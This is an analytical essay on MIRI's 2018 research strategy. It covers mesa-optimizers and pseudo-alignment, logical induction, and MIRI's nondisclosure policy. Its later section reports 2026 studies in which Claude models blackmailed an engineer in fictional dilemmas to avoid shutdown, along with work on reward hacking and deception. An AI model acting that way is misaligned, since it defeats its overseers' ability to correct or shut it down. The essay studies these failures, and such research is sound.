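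The program that trains a neural network is an optimizer, because it searches for parameters that reduce error. Hubinger and colleagues call this program the base optimizer and its measure of error the base objective. The trained network may be just a collection of rules of thumb, but it might also run a search of its own, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. They call a network that does this a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is a proposed opposite of "meta") and the goal of its search the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever goal happened to produce good results during training.

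These terms divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Soares had written that training a system to optimize for X might not yield a system that internally optimizes for X, which in these terms means that a developer can solve outer alignment and still fail at inner alignment.

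Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The programmers want it to reach doors, so the base objective is

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise.

But another objective fits the training mazes equally well:

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise.

An agent that pursues O_alt gets a perfect score in every training maze, so the training program has no basis for changing it. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, where the agent navigates skilfully to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned. They worried especially about pseudo-aligned systems that understand the base objective but pursue it during training only as a means to some other goal.

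The maze also helps explain why MIRI expected little from making existing systems more robust, that is, more dependable when conditions change. Suppose engineers improve the agent until it can cross any maze in poor light with a faulty camera. If it seeks red things, it will now reach red things more dependably. MIRI said only that an AGI built on the principles of 2018 would remain too opaque to align, however much such measures improved. The example suggests a reason, which is that test scores would measure how well the agent reached its goal, but someone would still have to look inside it to learn what the goal was. Some robustness testing would catch the problem, though, if the testers thought to vary the colour of the doors.

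Hubinger and colleagues called their comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" that would not survive close scrutiny. They said the conditions under which training produces a mesa-optimizer were very poorly understood. They also assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent goal, without knowing whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

Still, the definitions spread, and the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) repeats them almost unchanged. They are the best public example of what Soares meant by naming the problem, and mixed evidence for his strategy. They gave researchers a precise way to state a worry that the update had only described loosely, but this took only ordinary machine learning vocabulary and a toy example, without first rebuilding the theory of optimization. Names can also mislead, and *Dreams of AI alignment*, an essay on the danger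 of suggestive terms in the field, lists "mesa objective" as one of them.

### Two meanings of "optimization"

John Maxwell thought that MIRI was confusing itself with the word "optimize". Commenting on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), the LessWrong post that linked to the update, he quoted Soares's sentence about training a system to optimize for X. He objected that MIRI used the word both for the mathematical search that trains a network and for an agent steering the world towards what it wants. He thought the two had little in common, because the known algorithms for them are often quite different.

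*Selection vs Control*, an essay written in response to the work on mesa-optimizers, accepts the distinction and develops it. A selection process, such as training a neural network, can try many candidates, evaluate each, and keep only the best. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile steering toward its target, has only one attempt, so every step matters.

Selection and control often occur together, which answers Maxwell's objection. A chess program controls a real game, in which it can't take back a move, by selecting among thousands of possible continuations. The most powerful controllers that people know how to build contain a search. So a training process that selects for good control may well produce a system that searches, and mesa-optimizers remain a concern.

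Maxwell was still right that the word "optimizer" covered two different things, and the difference affects safety. Hubinger and colleagues counted only systems that search. Their definition excludes a thermostat, and also a plant, which achieves complicated results in a complicated environment with no goal written down inside it. An AI system like this could do serious harm without meeting the definition or planning to deceive anyone. The essay ends with an admission that its subject remains somewhat confusing. This supports Soares's claim that the concept was not ready for precise work, although he was referring to confusion he had not created himself.

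### Whether there is a theory to find

MIRI's more serious opponents agreed that alignment was hard but doubted that it required a breakthrough like Newton's. Paul Christiano, whose work MIRI admired, thought that researchers could make progress with existing machine learning. He argued that AGI might be "prosaic", meaning built without any fundamental new insight into intelligence, and that researchers should in that case learn to align the kinds of systems that already exist. He proposed, for example, to have a person answer hard questions with the help of several AI assistants, train a new model on the results, and repeat the process with the new model as the assistant. Yudkowsky objected in 2018 that a small flaw in the assistants could grow with every round, and that finding a way to prevent this would be about as hard as solving alignment itself.

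A commenter called rk asked under Bensinger's post whether somebody who was unsure could support both approaches. It seems they could, because neither approach depends on the other failing. MIRI's research would matter most if intelligence depends on insights nobody has yet, and Christiano's would matter most if it does not.

The deeper disagreement is about whether good reasoning can be described by a precise theory. According to Jessica Taylor's 2017 summary of his views, Christiano saw reasons to expect the details of good reasoning to be "messy". Richard Ngo also doubted in 2018 that rationality has a crisp theory. If they were right, then in the terms of the analogy, there would be no laws of motion for Beth's institute to discover by studying cannonballs.

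Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that people on both sides often had different claims in mind. ("Highly reliable agent designs" is another name for the agent foundations work.) They separated four cases for the research:

- *Incidental utility.* The research teaches something useful about AI safety, whether or not it deserves priority.
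- *Deconfusion.* People have no hope of aligning advanced AI until they are less confused about agency, but they may not need a precise theory at the end.
- *Precise specification.* Researchers can find a theory of rationality exact enough to build an aligned agent from the ground up.
- *Prediction.* Researchers can find a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, including one that somebody else has built by methods nobody understands.

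To succeed at precise specification, a theory needs to let us understand at least one advanced AI system well enough to predict its behaviour satisfactorily. To succeed at prediction, it must do this for every advanced AI system, which is much harder. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had claimed the latter, though some critics seemed to be attacking it. John Wentworth, who worked on related questions, did say he was aiming for it.

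The objection about messiness applies to the arguments based on precise specification and prediction, but MIRI's stated case in 2018 was deconfusion. Demski wrote that year that he didn't believe in a "true rationality" out in the world, but was still confused and worked on agent foundations for that reason. MIRI also did not expect an answer as compact as Maxwell's equations.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, argued that MIRI's theories would always be fairly imprecise and therefore of little help. He reasoned that engineers can build many layers on an exact theory, as they do with physics, but that each step from an imprecise theory to a finished system adds an assumption that may be false, so the conclusions soon become unreliable. Daniel Dewey, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted that even a precise theory would be enough, because researchers already had an exact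 description of an ideal learner, AIXI, and it did not seem to have been applicable to any real AI system. Ngo added in 2020 that research on machine-learning systems also removes confusion, so agent foundations may not be the best way to do it.

I find nothing in the update that answers Shah. The rocket analogy makes the gap easy to miss, because Newton's mechanics is about as precise as a theory can be. Once Beth's colleagues have it, they can calculate an orbit, then a transfer between orbits, then a landing. If MIRI expected only to become less confused, it needed a different example, in which a rough but better understanding was enough to make a dangerous technology safe.

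### Direct work on alignment in 2026

Rice and Manheim condensed the dispute into a logical formula, in which one condition for prioritizing MIRI's research is that safety work on machine-learning systems is unlikely to succeed. By 2026, researchers had some evidence on this condition. The third step of Soares's argument had also proved largely correct, since gradient descent had produced systems far more capable than those of 2018, while his questions about "optimization" and "aiming" were still open.

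Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave part of the work to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Teams of five agents read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open model, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They worked on ten failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents' best methods closed part of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the measure of success). On all ten failures, the model also improved on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

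On seven of the failures, the agents also did better than the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers. The comparison favours the agents because they made about 150 scored attempts at each failure, while the researchers could not revise their proposals. In another experiment, the somewhat weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

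These results are evidence against the view that useful alignment work must wait for a theory of agency. We can learn less from them about the harder problem MIRI had in mind. The agents could make progress only because someone had already written a test for each failure. Chen and colleagues say that when a failure is new or rare and has no test, the agents have nothing to improve against. Soares could fairly claim this as support for his view that naming a problem is half the work of solving it. But people had named sycophancy and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests) by watching how chatbots behave, without the kind of foundations MIRI was looking for.

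*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to MIRI's worry because it examines whether good behaviour learned in one situation carries over to another. In fictional dilemmas, earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well reduced its rate of misconduct surprisingly little, from 22% to 15% across three such tests. When the training examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%. Even then, broader audits of the model's behaviour showed less improvement than the tests did.

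Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on a very different set of examples: conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The AI is never in danger itself and takes no action. This training used about a twenty-eighth as much text, but achieved the same result on the test and a better one on the broader audit.

The first half of this experiment resembles the maze with red doors, because the model saw thousands of examples of the right action but did not learn quite what its trainers wanted. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they gave two models identical alignment training. The models adopted different values depending on which documents about their intended character they had read beforehand. The examples alone did not determine what the models learned to value, much as Soares had feared.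 The second half of the experiment counts against MIRI's position, because trainers found a remedy by ordinary trial and error, and it also worked in situations unlike the training.

Kutasov and colleagues admit that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. They suspect that the model mistook the test for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories often do. Misconduct was more frequent when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. This is a practical example of Soares's old puzzle. To know what the test measured, researchers would need to know whether the model was reasoning about the real world or about a story, and nobody has a precise account of the difference.

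Training aimed at Claude's character had limits too. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Afterwards the models still gave different answers when asked about their own beliefs than when asked about Claude's. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that showed no misconduct on the tests with fictional dilemmas. The result fits Soares's worry that a system's own goals may differ from the ones its makers trained it for, but it is weak evidence because the beliefs a model reports may not guide its actions.

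Researchers might also fail to notice that they were wrong. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-run alignment research could convince people that a badly misaligned system was safe, even if none of the AIs doing it meant any harm. Much of the work is hard to check, and the separate results would share assumptions, methods and training data, so they would tend to be wrong in the same direction. A large body of evidence could then look much stronger than it was. This is close to what MIRI meant by talking nonsense without noticing, though here many experiments would seem to support the nonsense.

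Kutasov and colleagues concede part of this about their own work. They write that their audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic on its own. They also think that models are not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to be catastrophic. If so, the absence of a catastrophe is poor evidence that direct alignment work has succeeded, because current models would probably not have caused one even if their training had failed.

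## Logical induction, MIRI's example of a deconfusing result

Logical induction was the example of MIRI's own deconfusion work that the 2018 update discussed at most length. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or disproved, a problem the 2014 agenda had called logical uncertainty.

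### The confusion

Someone who hasn't looked up the 87,653rd digit of pi might say there is a 10% chance that it is a 7, which seems sensible. Ordinary probability theory does not permit this answer, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic alone, so in the logician's sense "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and the person must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the same rule forces the probability down to 0. The theory therefore describes only reasoners who already know everything that follows from what they know, a property philosophers call logical omniscience.

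Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two ways of being unsure what a computer will print. The output may depend on a coin toss that nobody saw, in which case thinking won't help and one has to look at the coin. Or the computer may print whether some late digit of pi is even, and one hasn't worked out the digit. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, handles the first case well but doesn't help with the second, where the only new "evidence" is more thought.

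Mathematicians deal with the second case all the time. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers in 2013, it seemed reasonable to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. But no theory specified how much more confident to be. MIRI cared because an AI system that reasons about computer programs, or about its own future decisions, will constantly face questions it could answer in principle but has no time to work out.

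The statistician I. J. Good described the problem in 1950, and several philosophers later proposed that a reasoner needs to respect an implication only after finding its proof. This removes the contradiction but doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof is found.

### Beliefs as prices

The solution adapts an older argument about betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended ordinary probability theory by showing that anyone who breaks its rules will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the customer can also arrange a sure win, so avoiding every Dutch book requires logical omniscience. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 called for a weaker standard. Garrabrant and colleagues supplied one by limiting the bookmaker's computing power.

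"Logical Induction" describes a stock market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each statement and has to buy or sell shares at that price when anyone asks. A price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%.

A separate process slowly proves theorems and outputs them. On day *n* it might output every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner tries to predict these outputs, preferably long before they appear.

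The reasoner's opponents are traders, which are programs that buy and sell based on the prices so far. A trader is "efficiently computable" if the time needed to compute its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

The paper includes a sample day's trading. The market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. A trader who knows some arithmetic and thinks the market too sure of Goldbach buys four shares of the first, sells three of the second and sells one of the third. The cost is

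4 × 0.90 − 3 × 0.05 − 1 × 0.98 = $2.47.

The four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the three. It must pay out $1 if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so it gains 53 cents in that case and $1.53 otherwise.

Many statements remain unsettled on any given day, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every "world" still possible. A world is a way of labelling every statement true or false, and it is still possible if it fits the announcements so far. A trader exploits the market if, across all days and all such worlds, its potential losses are limited but its potential gains are not. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is a logical inductor.

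Suppose the reasoner priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked about $50 by then, and from that day on it gains 50 cents a day without further risk. A trader can also profit from statements that can never be proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two statements is true, but cannot prove either one. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

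### The digits of pi

Suppose now that the reasoner prices "this digit is a 7" at 5 cents for digits of pi that nobody has computed. A trader buys one share in each of 1,000 different digits and pays $50. About 100 of these digits turn out to be 7s, so the shares bring in about $100. The trader's expected gain is

1,000 × (0.10 − 0.05) = $50.

The digits have to be different because a thousand shares in a single digit would either win $950 or lose $50, and the outcome would show nothing about whether 5 cents was a reasonable price.

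The trader in the actual proof is more cautious. It never holds more than one unsettled share in total, and buys again only as earlier purchases are settled. It may lose money at first, but since a tenth of the digits are 7s in the long run, its losses are limited and its profits eventually grow without limit. This is exploitation, so a logical inductor can't keep pricing such shares at 5 cents. It can't keep pricing them at 15 cents either, because another trader would then profit by selling. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents.

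The argument fails if someone can predict the digits. A fast program can compute the thousandth digit of pi, and a trader running that program would push the price to $0 or $1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore choose digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is too long to write down. They prove that if digits this far out are as hard to predict as they look, a logical inductor learns to give each one a 10% chance of being a 7 until the digit is known.

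### How the algorithm sets prices

It is easy to demand prices that no efficient trader can exploit, but less obvious that such prices exist. There are infinitely many traders, and each can react to prices that the reasoner sets in response to the traders. The main theorem of the paper is that a computer program can nevertheless produce them. Each day the program does the following:

1. It adds one more trader to its list, in an order that eventually includes every efficiently computable trader.
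2. It simulates copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could take a copy past its budget.
3. It combines all the copies into one giant trader. The copy of trader *k* with budget *b* gets a weight of 2^(−*k*−*b*), so the combined losses stay limited.
4. It searches for prices at which the giant trader can gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars on day *n*, whichever statements turn out to be true.

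The giant trader can then never gain more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1 in total. If any trader could make unlimited gains at limited risk, one of its copies could too, and so could the giant trader that includes this copy. Since the giant trader can't, no efficient trader exploits the market.

The fourth step depends on a result from topology, Brouwer's fixed point theorem. Suppose a rule raises the price of whatever the giant trader wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell. As long as the trader's orders change smoothly with the prices, the theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the giant trader either does nothing or makes trades that cannot profit, such as buying a share for the full $1. The program finds a close approximation to these prices by trying one list after another until one works.

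The smoothness condition also deals with a version of the liar paradox, a statement that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is 40 cents, the statement is true and everyone should buy, but if it is 60 cents, the statement is false and everyone should sell. Traders who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the market with no stable price. The condition makes traders change their orders gradually as the price changes, so at some point they neither buy nor sell, and the price of such statements approaches 50 cents.

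### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed their criterion to secure only two of them, that a computer can calculate the probabilities and that no efficient bookmaker can exploit them. Ten others then followed as theorems. Most of the proofs have the same form: if the prices lacked the property, some trader could make unlimited money. Among the results are these:

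- The price of every statement eventually settles down. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever.
- A logical inductor learns patterns before it sees the proofs. If a fast program prints only true theorems, the inductor comes to price the *n*th one near $1 by day *n*, however long the proof takes to arrive. The paper compares this with G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.
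- If exactly one of three statements must be true, their prices come to add up to about $1, even while nobody knows which one it is.
- The price of a statement that the axioms can neither prove nor refute does not approach 0 or $1.
- A logical inductor trusts its later opinions. Roughly, if it learns that it will one day think a statement at least 95% likely, it already thinks so now.

The last property is relevant to the Löbian obstacle, a proof-based system's difficulty in trusting its own reasoning. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the paper, explains how replacing proof with high probability makes a useful kind of self-trust possible. This self-trust has exceptions for self-referential statements like the one about its own price, where the inductor can predict that its later self will be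 wrong. It also covers only beliefs, while an agent that builds a successor has to trust the successor's actions as well.

All these guarantees concern the long run, which is a serious weakness. If every price on day 23, or on each of the first million days, were replaced with zero, the reasoner would still be a logical inductor, because the criterion allows any finite number of mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a day by which its price is sure to be close to $1. Such a program would make it possible to test whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do.

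"Logical Induction" says that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime" and are not for practical use. It gives no figure for the running time because that depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the candidate prices. The program also has no way to choose which statements to work on, so someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture cannot make it concentrate on that question rather than on every other statement in the language.

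Logical inductors clearly lack two of the five remaining properties on the list, efficiency and the ability to direct one's attention. They also lack a third, certainty about a general law after seeing all its instances, which no method can combine with some of the other properties. It is unclear whether they have the last two, one of which matters for MIRI's work on decisions. An agent comparing its options has to work out what would happen if it did something it will not do. If the agent is a fixed program, that action is mathematically impossible. Logical inductors may well give sensible answers before they rule out the supposition, but nobody had proved that they do.

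### The paper as a witness

In the 2018 update, Soares was excited that MIRI could now write down a theory of how to assign "sane-seeming" probabilities to mathematical facts, when a few years earlier it had been unable to write down any. He was not much interested in the theorems themselves. He called the paper "an artifact witnessing that deconfusion", meaning that its existence showed its authors had become less confused, and added that writing it had helped them further. He wrote that logical inductors give at least a clue about why people use words like "probably" when they talk about mathematics, but he did not claim that the problem was solved.

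The contrast between before and after is a little too sharp. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Abram Demski with an earlier computable method, published in 2012, whose probabilities also become consistent in the limit. Marcus Hutter and others proposed another method in 2013, though no computer can even approximate it. The new work added probabilities that become reasonable long before the proofs are found. Earlier writers had also named the problem clearly and listed what they wanted from a solution, but they hadn't agreed on what would count as one. The criterion offered a plausible answer. MIRI had no comparable list for alignment as a whole, so success with logical induction is limited evidence that the same approach would work for alignment.

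Still, logical induction is unusually good evidence that someone has become less confused. Deriving ten desired properties from one simple condition suggests that the researchers had found something real, and a sceptic can check the proofs without trusting MIRI. The proofs don't establish that this understanding will help anyone align an AI system, and Soares admitted that MIRI still relied mostly on abstract arguments for that claim.

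Soares also complained, in a footnote, that he knew of no place in AI to publish a paper whose message was that its authors used to be confused about X and could now say Y. He thought one reason was that Y usually sounds obvious once somebody has said it, so it is hard to present as an impressive result. He believed this had damaged the papers he wrote for academic publication, which did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what had confused him, and he apologised for it. He often met readers who had tried to work out MIRI's motives from its papers and had badly misunderstood them.

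Logical induction partly escaped this problem. The shorter version appeared in the 2017 proceedings of TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge that draws computer scientists, philosophers and economists. Its introduction opens with mathematicians' uncertainty about unproved conjectures and uses the digit of pi to show why probability theory fails, before turning to the criterion. So a paper that began with a confusion did find an academic audience, though not at one of the large machine learning conferences, and this paper also had theorems. Soares's complaint applies better to work that produces a clearer question but no theorems.

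Much of MIRI's record was of that less provable kind. Besides logical induction, Soares credited MIRI with helping people understand that AI accidents are an important risk and that an aligned AI is possible in theory. He also credited it with early statements of problems such as corrigibility and the Löbian obstacle, and with reflective oracles, timeless decision theory and its successors, and smaller results such as a way for programs to cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

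### What outsiders made of it

According to Good Ventures' grant page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research. Open Philanthropy doubted that MIRI's approach to AI safety was as valuable as other approaches, and it found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. The logical induction paper came out the following month.

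In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* lists a very positive review of logical induction as one of two main reasons for the grant. The unnamed reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. The other main reason was that Open Philanthropy had made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

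In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI told supporters that the funder had "updated favorably" about its technical output since the logical induction paper. It had, but the change was narrower than the size of the grant suggests. On balance, the opinions and arguments of its technical advisers still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. It had become more confident only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from other work on AI safety. It also said that it would not normally make such a grant based on one review. One expert's enthusiasm seems to have eased its doubts about the research's quality more than its doubts about relevance. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 in February 2019, after a separate process.

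Soares reported that most people working on AI safety looked at MIRI "kind of funny" when it said it was excited about logical induction. He also acknowledged the most obvious objection, that machine learning researchers do not use logical induction, and replied that they were never supposed to.

Garrabrant and colleagues give a better reply in the paper itself, where they compare their algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which describes an ideal forecaster that no computer can run. Solomonoff's method is to consult many experts, reward the accurate ones and penalise the complicated ones, and engineers now routinely use simpler forms of it. Logical induction adds a new kind of expert, a trader, which need not predict anything. If a statement and its negation together cost 80 cents, a trader can buy both for a guaranteed profit without understanding either,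 and its purchases correct the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that engineers could turn this idea into practical tools, or at least relate their shortcuts to an ideal method known to behave well.

They outlined a test in which researchers could choose a narrow subject, assemble some fast and simple traders, use gradient descent to find roughly stable prices, and see whether the system learned to respect logical patterns. In 2016 they described this as an open empirical question. A good result would have given MIRI the concrete demonstration its case lacked, and a poor one would also have been informative.

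Theorists could use logical induction without waiting for a fast version. Garrabrant and colleagues expected logical inductors to replace the all-knowing reasoners that game theory and economics often assume. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, took a step in this direction by moving from beliefs to choices. Its agents face a series of decisions, including bets on remote digits of pi and games against other agents, and learn which strategies deliver the predicted rewards.

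## The decision to keep research undisclosed by default

In 2018, MIRI announced a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most new results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", usually because of "a specific anticipated safety upside". MIRI had published logical induction in full after concluding that the result was not dangerous. Under the new policy, a similar discovery would stay inside the organisation until somebody made a case for releasing it.

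University researchers normally publish their results unless they have a reason not to. MIRI decided to keep most of its future results private unless someone chose to release them, usually because they expected the release to make AI safer. Looking harmless was usually not enough to justify releasing a result. MIRI did not specify who would decide, how long a result would stay private, or when anyone would review it.

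According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), most of its research outside the new programme was also nondisclosed by default, and its public work was not representative of the whole. Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he and MIRI had agreed to treat his research agenda as "a reasonable exception". Someone replied to his post that if everyone working on a project thinks it should obviously be public, then it should be, without any bureaucracy. But they warned that people in machine learning are rewarded so heavily for publishing that they will often think a result is obviously safe when the evidence doesn't support it.

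Soares said he was trying to convey how he thought about the decision, not to give an argument that would lead any rational person in his position to make the same choice. Gaps in his reasoning therefore don't prove that MIRI chose badly, but they do limit how far other groups should copy the policy.

### Haste, half-formed ideas and the cost of explaining them

MIRI's first reason was that it was in a hurry to reduce existential risk. That is a reason for secrecy only if publishing would slow MIRI down more than it would speed up everyone else. Otherwise, a group in a hurry might just as well publish everything at once so that others can help.

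Part of Soares's reasoning was that few outsiders could use MIRI's half-formed ideas. He compared them to Faraday's journal, which most scientists could skip while they waited for Maxwell's equations. MIRI would wait to share its ideas until they were clearer, or until it was approached by a project that was committed to the common good, careful about security and seriously interested in deconfusion.

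Soares's comparison partly works against him, because Maxwell started from Faraday's work. If Faraday had shown it only to close colleagues, one of them would have needed Maxwell's ability to develop it. MIRI was in effect betting that it already employed such a person or could hire one. Soares did say that secrecy would feel like a much greater loss to him if others were openly discussing the same confusions and were equally worried about them, but he saw little sign of this.

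Soares also wanted to save the time and attention that researchers spend explaining themselves. He wrote that people find it hard to appreciate how much they think about outside opinion until they spend a long time in a closed room, having promised themselves that nothing said there will get out soon. Startup founders report that "stealth mode" helps them focus. Soares added that scientists working early in a subject's development have often worked alone or far from their peers, perhaps because this let them develop a new view of the subject without constantly translating it into the old terms.

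MIRI did not consider focus a major reason by itself, and researchers can get much of the benefit without a secrecy rule by putting off writing, as Soares was doing with a paper on the tiling agents problem. Soares also knew that writing less has a drawback, since he believed that writing the logical induction paper had itself reduced confusion.

MIRI thought that a small group could manage without the rest of the field. Soares based this on his reading of history and on his view that researchers must clear up some confusions before they can tackle others. On this view, extra people help less than one might expect, because most of them are waiting for the same earlier step. He also thought that MIRI's staff shared a taste for fundamental questions and had learned useful habits from their past results.

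But when each step of a project depends on the ones before it, an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows, and outsiders are good at finding mistakes. John Maxwell raised a related point in a comment on Bensinger's post about the update. He cited a NASA practice in which three teams write the same software separately and the finished system follows the majority when they disagree. By analogy, one AI safety team might overlook a fatal flaw that several teams would be unlikely to miss. Secrecy stops teams from copying one another's errors, but it also prevents them from comparing their answers.

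### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

MIRI also feared that a better understanding of alignment might help people build more powerful AI. Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain why this was hard to predict.

Interval arithmetic is an example of a discovery that is safe to share, because it doesn't help anyone train neural networks faster. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so small rounding errors build up in long calculations. In interval arithmetic, the program replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. For a number between 3.9 and 4.1, the program gives a square root between 1.97 and 2.03. The user then knows how large the error can be, but the calculation is no faster.

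Probability theory had a very different effect. It was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, although nobody can sort photographs of cats with it alone, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Researchers still use it to think about their algorithms. A typical classifier, for example, gives each possible label a probability, and the training program penalises it for giving the correct label a low one.

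If insights about alignment resembled interval arithmetic, MIRI would want to spread them as widely as possible, especially once they were easy to explain. If they resembled probability theory, publishing might do more harm than good. Soares did not know which they would resemble and thought it might take five or ten years to see where an insight led. He concluded that MIRI should be cautious and prepared to wait a very long time before releasing its results.

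The 2017 programme had something in common with each example. MIRI was looking for a foundation for optimization that would apply as broadly as gradient descent, so the programme looks more like probability theory. But MIRI was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or efficiency, and Soares said that its algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. That is only partly reassuring, because neural networks were also impractical for decades before engineers made them work.

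A clearer case from the years since is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the training program steers the model towards the kind they prefer. *On closed door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, recounts that researchers developed this method for alignment, but that it also made chatbots commercially successful and so helped pay for more capabilities research. People still dispute whether it did more harm than good. The case supports MIRI's worry about alignment research in general, but it is weaker evidence about deconfusion because engineers could apply this training method directly.

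MIRI's fear is also in tension with its claim that outsiders had little use for its ideas. An idea too vague to help with alignment is probably too vague to help anyone build a stronger system, at least for a while. Soares could answer that the danger was long-term, but over ten years, other alignment researchers might also have found good uses for the idea.

Short timelines further weaken the argument for nondisclosure. If deep learning was already close to AGI in 2018, a new theory from MIRI would have had little time to inspire more powerful methods before AGI arrived, so keeping it private would have prevented little harm. Soares accepted this, but MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a disclosure policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

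One of MIRI's reasons, haste, matters most if AGI is close, while another, the risk of helping capabilities research, matters most if it is far away. A group that is unsure of the date can reasonably give some weight to both, but not full weight to both at once. AI developers have advanced very quickly since 2018 using gradient descent, so hiding early work on a slow alternative to it probably protected the world less than MIRI had hoped.

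### Reports from closed rooms

The remaining reason is the one MIRI based on its own observations, which was that researchers who expected to publish seemed to censor their own thinking. Many of them, including Soares by his own account, would "flinch away from having insights" because they knew that an idea about alignment might have dangerous uses and that working out what these were took a lot of effort. Someone who looks only for ideas fit to share with everybody has to ignore many that are "only probably safe", and Soares thought these might include most of the deep ideas MIRI needed.

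MIRI had tested this informally by holding "closed" research retreats and setting aside closed rooms. Participants understood that no idea would leave the group, except perhaps after a long and irritating process and with everyone's active support. Researchers reported that they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely.

This is weak evidence, because MIRI did not report how many people took part, give an example of an idea they would otherwise have missed, or compare a closed retreat with an open one. The researchers also knew what the arrangement was supposed to achieve, and people who feel freer may produce more bad ideas too. In 2020, MIRI noted that small research retreats seemed to produce an unusual number of productive conversations, and supposed that much of their energy came from being new and short. The closed retreats may therefore have gone well mainly because they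 were retreats. This explanation applies less to the closed rooms, though they were also new.

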